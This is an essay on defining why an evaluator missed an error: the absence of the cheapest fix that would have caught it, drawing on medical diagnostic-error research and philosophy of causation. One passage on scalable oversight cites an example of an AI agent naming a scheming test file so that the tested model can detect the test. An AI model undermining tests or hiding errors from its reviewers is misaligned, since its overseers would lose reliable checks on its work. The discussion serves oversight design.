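# Defining the cause of an evaluator's missed error by the intervention that would have fixed it

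## Why missed errors are hard to sort into missing knowledge and weak reasoning

An evaluator is a person or an AI system that judges whether a piece of work is correct, such as a code reviewer, a journal referee, an auditor or a language model that grades the output of other models. A missed error is an error in the work that the evaluator did not report. All evaluators miss some errors, and people who run evaluations usually want to know why they missed them.

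Take an invented case. A programmer submits a change to a website's login system, some three hundred lines long, and one of those lines stores each user's password as an MD5 hash. A hash function turns a password into a fixed-length string that nobody can easily turn back, so a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords themselves. MD5 dates from the early 1990s, and security engineers have long treated it as broken. Cryptographers produced two different inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004. What matters more for passwords is that MD5 runs very fast, so a thief can hash billions of guesses a second and look for matches. The reviewer reads the change, leaves a comment about a variable name and approves it. (Experimenters have put the same flaw in front of real reviewers, but this reviewer is made up.)

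The reviewer may never have learned that MD5 is unsafe for passwords. They may have known it well enough to say so at once if asked, but not thought of it while reading. Or they may have skimmed past the line.

The cause of a missed error determines what to change. A reviewer who never learned the relevant fact needs training or a list of banned functions. One who knew it but didn't think of it may need only a checklist or another ten minutes, and one who skimmed may need shorter changes to review. These fixes cost very different amounts, and a team that guesses the cause wrong can pay for a training course and still miss the same errors.

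People who supervise AI systems face the same choice. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let evaluators judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that missed errors will become a bigger problem as AI agents take over research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Some of them will also look nothing like human mistakes. The paper's example is an agent that writes a test for scheming (covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who passed that file would almost certainly know that models can read file names. As in the MD5 case,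 it is unclear whether the reviewer lacked a fact or failed to think, and the oversight team still has to pick something to change.

### Two labels for the same miss

The usual sorting has two bins. A knowledge deficit means that the evaluator lacks a fact or concept needed to recognise the error. A reasoning limit means that the evaluator has the needed facts but does not carry out the inference that exposes the error. (The reviewer who skimmed past the line fits neither very well.)

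The facts an evaluator needs to catch an error depend on how much inference they can do. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each review code that hashes passwords with MD5. Ana has memorised the rule against this, so she objects with hardly any reasoning. Ben has never met the rule, but he works out the danger because he knows that MD5 is fast and that thieves steal databases and guess passwords at leisure. Carl knows exactly what Ben knows, but approves the code. His miss was a failure of reasoning, because Ben caught the error with the same facts, but it was also a lack of knowledge, because he didn't know Ana's rule. Examining Carl more closely would not rule out either description.

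A small idealisation makes this sharper. Let *K* be the stock of facts an evaluator has stored, *d*(*K*) the number of inference steps from those facts to the conclusion that the work contains the error, and *r* the number of steps the evaluator takes before giving a verdict. The evaluator misses the error exactly when

*d*(*K*) > *r*.

Suppose Carl is four steps away from the error and takes only two. Teaching him Ana's rule adds a fact to *K* and cuts the distance to one. Giving him extra time raises *r* to four. Either would have let him catch the error, so we can't tell from the inequality whether missing knowledge or weak reasoning was at fault. Real reviewers don't reason in countable steps, but the point doesn't depend on the counting.

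Many missing facts can be worked out, so they would not count as missing knowledge if we kept that label for cases in which *d*(*K*) is infinite, where no amount of thinking is enough. Some facts would still qualify. Nobody can deduce that a particular version of a software library has a vulnerability its maintainers announced last Tuesday. But a reviewer who has heard nothing about MD5 can read its definition, find that it uses 64 short operations per block of input, and estimate how many guesses a graphics card can make per second. At ten billion, a modest estimate, a thief could try all 26⁸ (about 209 billion) passwords of eight lowercase letters in 21 seconds. The reviewer has then reconstructed the missing fact through reading and arithmetic. Hardly any reviewer would do this with forty files still to read, so it seems natural to say that they "didn't know", though it would be just as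 accurate to say that they didn't work it out.

A reviewer who catches the error when shown the code again with a hint, such as "check how this stores passwords", did not necessarily have the knowledge all along. The hint helps with reasoning, because it saves the reviewer a search through three hundred lines. It also gives them a new fact, that somebody suspects a fault in that spot. A reviewer who vaguely remembers that MD5 is old might object after the hint when they would not have objected before. In terms of the inequality, a hint can shorten *d* and raise *r* together, so a catch after a hint doesn't show which shortfall the reviewer had.

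### Counting causes in medicine

Medical researchers have tried for two decades to sort real cases into missing knowledge and weak reasoning. A physician's wrong diagnosis is similar to an evaluator's missed error because the evidence against the diagnosis was in the chart, or obtainable with one more test, and the physician did not act on it. The physician is not quite an evaluator, though, since the same person makes the judgement and checks it.

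*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. The researchers reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the physicians. Seven cases involved only errors they classed as nobody's fault. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which the physician stops considering alternatives once one diagnosis seems to fit. Faulty knowledge was uncommon. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) gives its share as around 3%.

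*A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (Croskerry and Campbell, 2021) examined physicians' thinking more closely in 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments. The departments' clinical chiefs, who also taught the psychology of clinical decisions, had each physician describe the case in detail and reflect on it with guidance. The investigators then looked for biases that met published definitions, gaps in knowledge, and working conditions such as fatigue. They identified 168 instances of bias, five or six per case. Anchoring on a first impression was the most frequent, with 16 instances. They also recorded working conditions 28 times and gaps in knowledge five times.

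Croskerry and Campbell treat five knowledge deficits as a low number, in line with the earlier 3%. Five is a small share of the 201 factors they list (2.5%), but the deficits appeared in five of the 30 cases, or one in six. The study also applied a stricter standard of proof to knowledge deficits than to biases. It counted only definite knowledge deficits but included "probable" biases, since nobody can observe a bias directly.

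In one of the five cases, a physician left kidney stones off the list of possible diagnoses for a patient with Crohn disease and abdominal pain. The error was classified as a knowledge deficit because the physician admitted not knowing how common kidney stones are in Crohn patients. Without that admission, the record would have shown only a failure to consider an alternative, and the natural label would have been premature closure.

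Croskerry and Campbell draw a real distinction between a physician who has never learned about a disease and one who could describe it in detail but never considers it. The two presumably need different help. Mamede and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell them apart in practice. They cite one of the 100 cases, in which a physician diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a high but stable white cell count. The patient had myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and the reviewers classified the error as overrating a clinical finding. But a physician can know of the syndrome without knowing that it sometimes looks like this, and so fail to think of it when it is relevant. In a randomised experiment by Mamede and colleagues, residents who better knew the features that distinguish look-alike diseases were less often swayed by a bias. The MD5 reviewer could similarly have learned years ago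 that MD5 is bad for signing files but never connected this with passwords.

Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, suggest that the 2005 review may have attributed hidden knowledge gaps to premature closure or failed rules of thumb. They had better access to the reasoning, because their 88 students wrote down their reasons after each of eight simulated cases, while software logged every screen they opened. Of 304 wrong diagnoses, they attributed 16% to inadequate knowledge, 24% to inadequate skills such as reading an electrocardiogram, and 10% to premature closure. Students know less than practising internists, so these shares cannot be used to correct the 3%. Braun and colleagues also explain why a skipped test is hard to classify. A student may not know which test the diagnosis requires, may not see that it matters for this patient, or may never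 have thought of the relevant disease. The screen log is identical in each case, so only the student's written explanation can be used to tell them apart.

Other counts are quite different, partly because studies label errors differently. In *Patient record review of the incidence, consequences, and causes*, Zwaan, de Bruijne and colleagues (2010) drew on 7,926 Dutch hospital records and named knowledge-based mistakes among the main causes of harmful diagnostic errors. Croskerry and Campbell object that this work lumped together physicians who lacked the knowledge and physicians who failed to apply it. In *Common contributing factors of diagnostic error*, Hooftman, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) found a knowledge factor in 38.5% of 109 reports on serious events, but their scheme defines that factor as an inability to apply existing knowledge to a novel situation. Croskerry and Campbell would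 call that a failure of thinking, so the 38.5% may not contradict the 3%.

### Why rereading the cases does not settle it

Reading old cases more carefully seems unlikely to help, partly because readers know the outcome. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and pick out the biases from a list. The physicians reported an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.75 when it implied a correct one. They also showed virtually no agreement on which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044.

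Croskerry and Campbell reasonably distrust studies built on written case histories, because these leave out the noise and pressure of a real department. They also argue that careful hindsight differs from hindsight bias. But all 30 of their own cases had gone wrong, so they could not see how often the same biases occur when the diagnosis is right. Faulty reasoning without a wrong diagnosis appears to be common. In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012) studied 247 patients with breathlessness, regardless of outcome. Reviewers found at least one fault in the diagnostic reasoning for 163 of them, but a diagnostic error for only 34.

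The researchers in that study also could not classify the faults by cause from the charts alone, so they interviewed the physicians. For example, a chart might lack a D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule out clots in the lungs. The study's scheme calls the omission a mistake if the physician wrongly believed a clot was unlikely, a violation if they wanted to avoid the follow-up tests, a lapse if they meant to order the test and forgot, and a slip if they ticked the wrong box. The chart has the same gap in all four cases. Even after the interviews, the "mistake" category included both a new physician who had not yet learned that antibiotics spoil a later sputum test and a physician who was already sure of another diagnosis. The knowledge and reasoning labels are supposed to separate these two cases.

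Interviews also have limits. The reviewers read the records about four months after the patients went home, so the physicians were explaining old decisions. They may not have been fully aware of their reasoning even when they made those decisions. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking study, assumes that clinicians reason quickly and partly unconsciously, and so are not fully aware of the steps they take.

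Missed errors would be hard to sort even if people remembered them better. A hospital that asks what caused its errors mostly wants to know whether to teach more medicine, teach habits of thought, or redesign the order form. That depends on what would have happened if something had been changed, which even a complete record of what did happen cannot show. But one can ask directly whether a particular change would have helped. For example, an automatic scanner that flags every use of MD5 and explains why it is unsafe would probably have led the reviewer to catch the error, whether they lacked the fact, failed to think of it, or skimmed past the line.

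The proposal considers the changes on a stated list that would have led the evaluator to catch the error, and defines the cause of the miss as the absence of the one that needs the fewest resources. It appears to have no single source. Its parts come from the philosophy of causation, statistics, accident research and studies of reviewers. Before anyone adopts it, they need to know whether it guides the design of evaluations and what it leaves out about the evaluator who missed the error.

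## Causes as things we could change: the philosophical basis

Some philosophers have long explained causes in terms of what people can change. Under a manipulability theory, roughly, C causes E if changing C would be a way of changing E. When these theories appeared, their main rival was a Humean regularity theory, under which C causes E if events like E regularly follow events like C. A regularity theory suits someone who only observes the world, while manipulability theorists began with people who want to get something done, such as a team lead who has just found out that a reviewer approved an MD5 password hash.

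### Handles and recipes

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher of history R. G. Collingwood argued that the word "cause" has three senses. In the sense used in practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, a cause is something we can produce or prevent, and by doing so we produce or prevent its effect. Dray, in *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, compares such a cause to a handle and repeats Collingwood's examples of a mosquito bite causing malaria and a damp room causing books to go mouldy.

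*Taking Control* (Strandin, 2020) reports Collingwood's view that doctors would dismiss as a sham any claim to have found the cause of a disease if it gave them no way to treat it. Strandin objects that some diseases surely have genetic causes that nobody can treat, which seems right. The proposal about missed errors has a similar problem. If none of the fixes on the stated list would have led the reviewer to catch the error, then by this definition the miss has no cause, though presumably something made the reviewer miss it.

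Douglas Gasking used manipulation to tell causes from effects in *Causation and Recipes* (1955). Iron glows when it is hot enough, and the heat and the glow arrive together, so timing can't show which causes which. But we have a general technique for heating things, putting them on a fire, and iron glows when we apply it. We have no general technique for making things glow. Gasking concluded that the heat causes the glow. Strandin restates these conditions in logical symbols and shows that they prevent an effect from ever causing anything else, because a cause needs a general technique of its own and an effect must lack one. That would rule out an ordinary explanation of a missed error, in which a short deadline makes the reviewer skim and the skimming makes them miss the error.

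Georg Henrik von Wright held in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) that *p* is a cause of *q* if we could bring about *q* by doing *p*, or prevent *q* by suppressing *p*. He also noticed that people who think they can do something believe that it will usually happen if they try and that it usually won't happen if they don't. The second belief is easy to forget when studying misses. Suppose a team lead gives a reviewer ten more minutes and the reviewer finds the MD5 line. We learn little from this unless the reviewer would have missed it without the extra time.

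In the most developed theory of this kind, Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) hold that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The theory handles the standard puzzle of why a low barometer reading doesn't cause the storm that often follows it. Low air pressure causes both, so nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down.

A freely chosen action can still be a bad test of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who watches the air pressure and freely sets a barometer needle to match it. The needle's position still correlates with storms but doesn't cause them. Another experimenter freely gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because of a placebo effect.

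### What makes a change a fair test

James Woodward replaced the free act with the intervention, a change to X that can affect Y only through X. For example, X could be whether a reviewer uses a checklist, Y whether they catch the error, and I whatever determines who gets a checklist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions that the variable I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y. The checklist examples are this report's own.

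1. I alone sets X. This fails if reviewers who get no checklist borrow one from a colleague.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. This fails if handing out checklists also tells reviewers that somebody is watching them, and they read harder for that reason.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X also causes I. This fails if the team lead gives checklists to the most careful reviewers.
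4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. This fails if the checklist comes with an extra half hour.

(Philosophers call a change "fat-handed" if it alters several possible causes at once, as the half hour does.)

The definition of a cause then follows quickly. According to Woodward, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, X is a total cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X alone would change Y, given some values of the other variables. The size of the effect in background circumstances *B* is

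E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1), *B*] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0), *B*].

If *Y* is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, each term is the chance of a catch. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation means that somebody set *X* rather than just observed it.

That distinction can matter a great deal. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful people who spend an hour on each change and catch 80% of errors, while the other half spend ten minutes and catch 20%. Suppose also that the time spent has no effect on how many errors they catch. In the records, hour-long reviews would catch four times as many errors. But if a manager made everyone spend an hour, the catch rate would still be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%.

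Carl would have caught the MD5 error with either Ana's rule or more time. Under Woodward's account, the missing rule and the missing steps are therefore both causes of the miss in the same sense, so both sides were right in the argument over whether he lacked knowledge or reasoned badly.

The reasoning label is also ambiguous. The statistician Paul Holland complained that it is unclear what it means to say that being female causes discrimination in hiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one might imagine changing the applicant's sex, the employer's beliefs about it or the biased practices themselves, and that the consequences could be quite different. "Weak reasoning caused the miss" is unclear in the same way. One could change the reasoning by giving the reviewer more time, splitting the question into smaller ones or swapping in a different reviewer, and perhaps only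 one of these changes would result in the error being caught. It is much easier to say what would happen if a particular fix were in place.

A fix can help in one way and hurt in another. Woodward borrows an example from Germund Hesslow, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk. If the two effects cancel exactly, the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause. Similarly, a checklist could raise the chance of catching an error by *a* but take *m* minutes away from reading, each of which would have raised that chance by *c*. The total effect is *a* − *mc*, which may be zero or negative. A team that wants to catch errors should care about the total effect, so the proposal has to use total causes.

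The proposal also leaves out some things that most people would call causes. Suppose a phone call interrupts the reviewer just before the MD5 line, and they never go back to it. If the phone hadn't rung, a fire drill would have interrupted them at the same moment. Silencing the phone would not have led to a catch, so it is not a sufficient fix. Yet the phone call surely did cause the miss. Interventionists can account for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how with an example of two gunmen, one of whom shoots while the other stands ready. Interventionists hold the second gunman fixed at what he actually did, which was nothing, and ask what difference the first gunman's shot made. Someone designing a review process can't assume that the fire drill won't happen. A better fix would be a rule that an interrupted reviewer starts the file again. Under the proposal, the absence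 of that rule could be the cause, which is useful for design but a poor description of what actually happened.

### Being a cause and being called the cause

Woodward's test counts many things as causes. The miss depended on the length of the change, the lack of a scanner, the programmer's decision to use MD5 and the reviewer's having been hired. Picking one of these as "the cause" is known as causal selection, and most philosophers who study the nature of causation have set it aside. David Lewis, whose theory defined causes by what would have happened without them, said he had nothing to say about the principles we use to select a cause, which he called "principles of invidious discrimination". Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* quotes the passage and uses "egalitarian" for the view that our ordinary concept of causation treats all the causes of an event alike.

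The proposal uses Woodward's test to identify which absent fixes were causes of the miss, then ranks those by cost to choose which one to call the cause. The two parts need separate defences, because someone could accept the test and reject the ranking.

*Accidents and Highway Design* (Commercial Motor, 1947) reports that the highway engineer G. T. Bennett proposed a definition very close to this one. He told the Institution of Highway Engineers that a cause is usefully defined only as a prior condition that people could practicably have eliminated, and without which the accident would not have happened. But he denied that any such cause matters more than another, since removing any one of them would have been enough to prevent the accident.

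Bennett was right that the accident depended equally on each of its causes, but it doesn't follow that a county council with money to rebuild three junctions should treat them equally. The word "practicable" already brings cost into his definition. Banning cars would have prevented every accident he had in mind, and he presumably left it out because nobody could do it at a tolerable cost. Practicability comes in degrees, so if cost decides which causes are listed, it's hard to see why it shouldn't also affect how they are ranked.

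Collingwood thought that the cause of a thing, for any given person, is the one of its conditions that the person can produce or prevent. Dray illustrates this with an explosion, for which a chemist, a night-watchman and an investigator from City Hall would each name a different cause. Dray suggests that if they argued about which was really the cause, somebody should point out that the answer depends partly on what steps each of them wants to take against future explosions.

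The MD5 miss works the same way. The reviewer could have read the file twice, the team lead could have insisted on shorter changes, and the maintainers of the programming language could have made the MD5 function print a warning. Each might sensibly name a different cause without disagreeing about what happened. On Strandin's reading, Collingwood would allow this, because every condition remains a condition whoever is looking, and only which one is called the "cause" changes. Collingwood also accepted the stranger consequence that "for a mere spectator there are no causes", a remark quoted in Popa's *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (2016).

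Dray sensibly does not go that far. A historian who can no longer prevent the explosion can still take the investigator's point of view and name the cause the investigator would have named. Similarly, a researcher who studies other people's misses can define causes by the interventions that were available to the team that ran the review, as long as the researcher says whose interventions they are.

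Ordinary people tend to select as the cause whatever broke a rule, rather than whatever would take the least effort to change. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave 18 undergraduates a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, and professors aren't but do anyway. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left to write down a message. The students tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, although the shortage depended on both. Bebb and Beebee describe this as one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy and list about fifteen later studies that support it, including one by Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe. People also tend to select whatever is statistically unusual.

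Hitchcock justifies this habit by arguing that a central function of picking out causes is to find interventions that will work alongside others that are feasible, expected and desirable. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no shortage of pens, so the rule-breaker is a good place to intervene. This argument partly supports the proposal, because it treats selecting a cause as a search for something worth changing.

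But the easiest fix may not involve the abnormal factor. In the story, the receptionist has already emailed the professors repeatedly, with no effect, so buying a second box of pens would probably be easier. Under the proposal, the lack of a second box would then be the cause of the problem, though hardly anyone would say so. Similarly, an investigator who finds that the reviewer skipped a required step will be inclined to stop there, even if adding an automatic scanner would have been easier than getting every reviewer to follow the step every time. The proposal is best understood as a new rule for using the word "cause" in a particular job, since it would be a bad account of what people already mean by the word.

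### Which absences count

Every cause under the proposal is an absence, such as a tool that nobody provided or time that nobody allowed. Some philosophers deny that absences cause anything. On a causal process theory, a cause must connect to its effect through a continuous process that transfers energy or something similar, and a missing checklist transfers nothing. Woodward's account allows absences to be causes. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, because the plant would have lived if an intervention had made the gardener water it. Woodward adds that biologists seem to reason this way too. In the bacterium *E. coli*, lactose leads to the production of an enzyme by disabling something that would otherwise block it. Biologists treat this relationship as causal even though no continuous process links the lactose to the enzyme.

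Woodward's test counts far too many absences as causes. In a standard example retold by Bebb and Beebee, Jack promises to water Jon's houseplant, forgets, and the plant dies. It would also have survived if the Queen had watered it, but she had never heard of the plant, and few people would say that she caused its death. Just as many absences would count as causes of a missed error, including the world's leading cryptographer not reading the change and nobody paying forty extra reviewers to look at it.

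The usual remedy is to count an absence as a cause only if somebody had reason to expect the missing thing. Jack's omission therefore counts and the Queen's doesn't, because only Jack had promised. Dray applies the same rule to history, so lightning's failure to strike Hitler on 31 August 1939 was not a cause of the Second World War.

Ranking by cost keeps the Queen's failure to water the plant among the causes, but nobody applying the ranking would name it, because getting her to Jon's flat would have cost far more than reminding Jack. Nobody would name the cryptographer or the forty reviewers either, for the same reason. The list of omissions may be endless, but someone looking for the one that is cheapest to correct can usually stop early.

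Ranking possible fixes by cost has an advantage over a rule based on expectations because it can identify a fix that no one had thought to demand. If no team in the industry uses a scanner, nobody expects one, and its absence breaks no norm. An investigator who looks only for broken norms will never name the missing scanner, however cheap it would be.

It can also pick out the wrong person. Suppose another neighbour was standing in Jon's hallway with a full watering can, but had promised nothing. Her help would have taken less effort than a call to Jack, so her failure to water the plant counts as the cause of its death. This is absurd as a verdict about blame, but it isn't bad advice to Jon about whom to ask next time. So the ranking seems principled for deciding what to change, but people who want to assign responsibility need a different one.

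Even for deciding what to change, cost alone isn't enough. A note telling the reviewer that this very line hashes passwords with MD5 would cost almost nothing to write, and with it the reviewer would almost certainly have caught the error. If the menu of interventions included such notes, every miss would have the same useless cause, a missing note, so whoever draws up the menu has to leave them out. They also have to decide which tools and training courses to list, and they will probably list the ones that seem normal to them. This is likely to bring back some of the norms that cost was supposed to replace.

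### Circularity and human abilities

One of the two standard objections to manipulability theories is that they are circular. To manipulate something is to cause it to change, so a theory that explains causation in terms of manipulation appears to rely on the concept it is meant to explain.

Von Wright replied that an action does not cause its own result. If the window doesn't open, nobody has opened it, so the link between opening a window and its being open is logical. Menzies and Price argued that we learn what "bringing about" means from doing things ourselves, before we have any general concept of a cause. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, has since said that he would rather not define causation. He wants to explain why creatures like us came to talk about causes, and he sees no harm in using causal words in that explanation.

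Woodward concedes that his theory does not reduce causation to anything more basic, since the four conditions that define an intervention use causal terms. He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this circularity is not vicious. To check whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, we need to know about other causal relationships, such as whether I affects Y by a separate route, but not whether X causes Y. If we did need to know that, we could not use an experiment to find it out. He also points out that his theory plainly conflicts with process theories about causation by absences, which an empty theory could not do.

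Strandin argues that Woodward's theory is still viciously circular as a definition of causation, but he keeps part of it as a guide to what we can infer from an intervention. The proposal needs only that part, because a team lead who wants to know why a reviewer missed an error doesn't need a definition of causation. The circularity still matters in practice, because nobody can learn from a trial of checklists without first assuming some other causal facts, for instance that being handed a piece of paper doesn't by itself make reviewers read more carefully.

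The other objection is that manipulability theories make causation depend on human abilities. Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, and nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price answered that the earthquake resembles smaller events that people can produce, such as the simulations that seismologists build. Woodward objects that a small model may behave very differently from a real earthquake. The model would have to share the real earthquake's causal processes, and the theory would then rely on causal facts unrelated to anyone's experience of acting.

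Woodward's own answer is that an intervention doesn't require a human. Any process with the right causal features counts, which is why scientists can learn from natural experiments. The intervention may not even have to be physically possible. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but perhaps nothing could move the moon without also disturbing the tides in some other way. We can still use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if only the moon's pull changed, and Woodward thinks that is arguably enough.

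This answer justifies only half of the proposal. Take two teams whose reviewers have the same knowledge, read the same code for the same time and miss the same MD5 line. One team already pays for a scanner but forgot to switch it on. The other would have to buy one, and could more cheaply have given its reviewer another half hour. Suppose that either a scan or the extra half hour would have led either team to catch the error. On Woodward's account, the lack of a scan and the lack of time were then causes of both misses, whatever the teams' budgets. But under the proposal, the cause is the unused scanner in one team and the missing half hour in the other, only because the costs of the fixes differ between the teams.

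If the cause of a miss is whatever the cheapest fix would have changed, then the cause depends on what each fix costs the laboratory. Collingwood would have accepted this, since he thought practical causes were relative to people, but it makes evaluators hard to compare. If one laboratory traces most of its misses to missing tools and another to lack of time, their evaluators may be equally good at everything, and the laboratories may only pay different prices for software. A report of the cheapest fix is therefore hard to interpret unless it also lists the other fixes that would have worked and what each would have cost.

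## The definition stated exactly, and the fixes it must exclude

Take one evaluator, one piece of work and one error that the evaluator missed. Let *A* be the menu of fixes, a stated list of changes that somebody could have made before the evaluator gave a verdict. For each fix *a* on the menu, let *Y*(*a*) equal 1 if the evaluator would have reported the error with that fix in place, and 0 if not. *Y*(0) stands for what happens with no fix, so *Y*(0) = 0 records the miss. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of the fix. The cheapest sufficient fix is then

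*a*′ = arg min { *c*(*a*) : *a* ∈ *A*, *Y*(*a*) = 1 },

which means the fix with the lowest cost among those that would have led to a catch. The cause of the miss is the absence of *a*′.

Carl, for example, would have caught the MD5 error with either Ana's rule or more time. If giving him a card with the rule on it takes fewer resources than giving him another half hour, the cause of his miss is that nobody gave him the card. We can identify this cause without deciding whether he lacked knowledge or reasoned badly.

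We never see *Y*(*a*) for a fix that the team didn't use, because Carl can't review the same code again as if for the first time. A practical version of the definition therefore uses the probability of sufficiency,

PS(*a*) = P(*Y*(*a*) = 1 | *Y*(0) = 0),

which is the chance that the fix would have led to a catch, given that without it the evaluator missed the error. A fix qualifies if PS(*a*) reaches a threshold *t*, and the cause is the absence of the cheapest fix that qualifies. PS(*a*) is not the catch rate among evaluators who have the fix, since many of them would have caught the error anyway, and estimating it takes some care.

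### Cheapest is not the same as smallest

The closest published formula comes from research on loan decisions. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) ask what an applicant should do after a bank's model rejects them. Their answer is the feasible set of actions that would change the decision at the lowest cost. Many earlier methods looked instead for the smallest change in the applicant's details that would have led to approval.

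The two answers can differ. In their example, the applicant earns 75,000 dollars a year and has 25,000 in the bank. The model lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches 225,000, and this applicant scores 200,000. The nearest successful applicant has the same salary and 5,000 dollars more in the bank. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance, which brings the score to 225,000 too. The raise moves the applicant further from where they started, but on Karimi and colleagues' measure it takes about half as much effort as the extra savings.

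*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) repairs an AI agent's failed run with the smallest successful change it finds. The system treats the run as a series of steps. For each step, a language model proposes three slightly altered versions, and the system reruns the later steps or, where it can't, predicts how they would have gone. A step counts as responsible if at least one altered version turns failure into success. Among the successful versions, the system keeps the one that shares the most text with the original step, position by position. On four benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing, it found a working repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs.

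A small repair helps someone find where a run went wrong, because it leaves the good steps alone, but it is little help to a team deciding what to buy. Suppose a language model reviews the MD5 code and concludes "no problems found". The smallest edit that corrects this miss replaces those three words, and nobody can apply that edit to the next review without already knowing the correct verdict. CausalFlow never alters the last step of a run, which rules out editing the final verdict directly, but the step before it may contain the same conclusion. A scanner, by contrast, might cost very little even if it changes almost every line of the review.

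The size of an edit also depends on how it is measured. Inserting one word at the start of a step moves every later word along by one, so a comparison by position counts a tiny edit as a complete rewrite. Bonagiri and colleagues compared their measure with edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions. Among steps where several repairs had worked, the same repair was smallest by both measures in 88% of steps overall, but in only 58% on each of the two browsing benchmarks.

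The preference for small repairs may also exclude the most effective ones. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer repaired 80.3% of its failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, though with larger edits. Someone ranking by cost would choose the cheapest method to run among those that worked, regardless of how much text it changed.

### What goes on the menu

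A fix belongs on the menu only if somebody could carry it out. Karimi and colleagues distinguish things a loan applicant can act on, such as a bank balance, from things that can change but nobody can set directly, such as a credit score. Nobody can set "better reasoning" directly either, so the menu should instead list the changes that might improve it. Seven kinds of fix seem enough to start with.

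Telling a reviewer where to look changes which parts of the work they read closely. Their knowledge and total time stay the same, so extra minutes on the password code leave fewer for everything else. Giving them more time lets them read for longer with the same facts and the same question. If they use the extra half hour to search the web, they also gain reference material, so anyone who tests extra time has to decide whether reviewers may look things up.

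Reference material, such as a list of unsafe functions, gives the reviewer facts, but the reviewer still has to notice when one applies. It doesn't change the deadline or the code. Training also provides facts without changing the conditions of the review, but the reviewer has to remember them while reviewing. A security course may also make people more careful for a few weeks, regardless of what it taught them.

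A tool takes over part of the reviewer's job. A scanner that flags MD5, for example, finds the line and explains the danger, while the reviewer's knowledge and time stay the same. Decomposition replaces the question of whether the change is correct with smaller questions, such as how it stores secrets and what it does with bad input, and somebody judges each answer separately. The reviewer and the code stay the same, and total time should too if the team wants to know whether the splitting itself helped. Whoever writes the smaller questions also passes on some of what they know about where errors are likely to be.

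Using a different evaluator keeps only the work and the conditions constant. This is the most fat-handed of the seven fixes, because two evaluators differ in knowledge, speed, mood and much else. It can still be the cheapest sufficient fix, because the definition requires only that a fix would have worked, for whatever reason.

All seven also apply when the evaluator is a language model. More time then means letting the model write more text as it reasons, and a different evaluator means another model.

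### A worked example

This table gives invented numbers for the reviewer who approved the MD5 password hash. The catch chances are values of PS(*a*).

| Fix | Cost per review (dollars) | Chance of a catch | False alarms per 100 correct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Standing instruction to check how changes store secrets | 1 | 0.55 | 5 |
| List of unsafe functions | 3 | 0.60 | 5 |
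| Automatic scanner | 8 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Training course, spread over a year of reviews | 15 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Separate questions about security | 25 | 0.75 | 7 |
| Thirty more minutes | 40 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Security specialist as reviewer | 120 | 0.90 | 3 |

At *t* = 0.5, six of the seven fixes qualify and the cheapest is the instruction, so the cause of the miss is that nobody told the reviewer to check how the change stored secrets. At *t* = 0.8, only the scanner and the specialist qualify, so the cause is the lack of a scanner. The cause changes because the investigator demands more certainty, even though the reviewer, the code and the miss are the same in both cases.

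An investigator can avoid picking a single threshold by working out the cause for every threshold. In the table, the cause is the missing instruction for any *t* up to 0.55, the missing list between 0.55 and 0.60, and the missing scanner between 0.60 and 0.95. Above 0.95 no fix qualifies. The other four fixes can never be the cause of this miss, because the scanner is cheaper than each of them and more likely to work. The list is the cause only in a range 0.05 wide, and any realistic estimate of these chances would be off by more than that, so an investigator who settled on the list would mostly be relying on estimation error.

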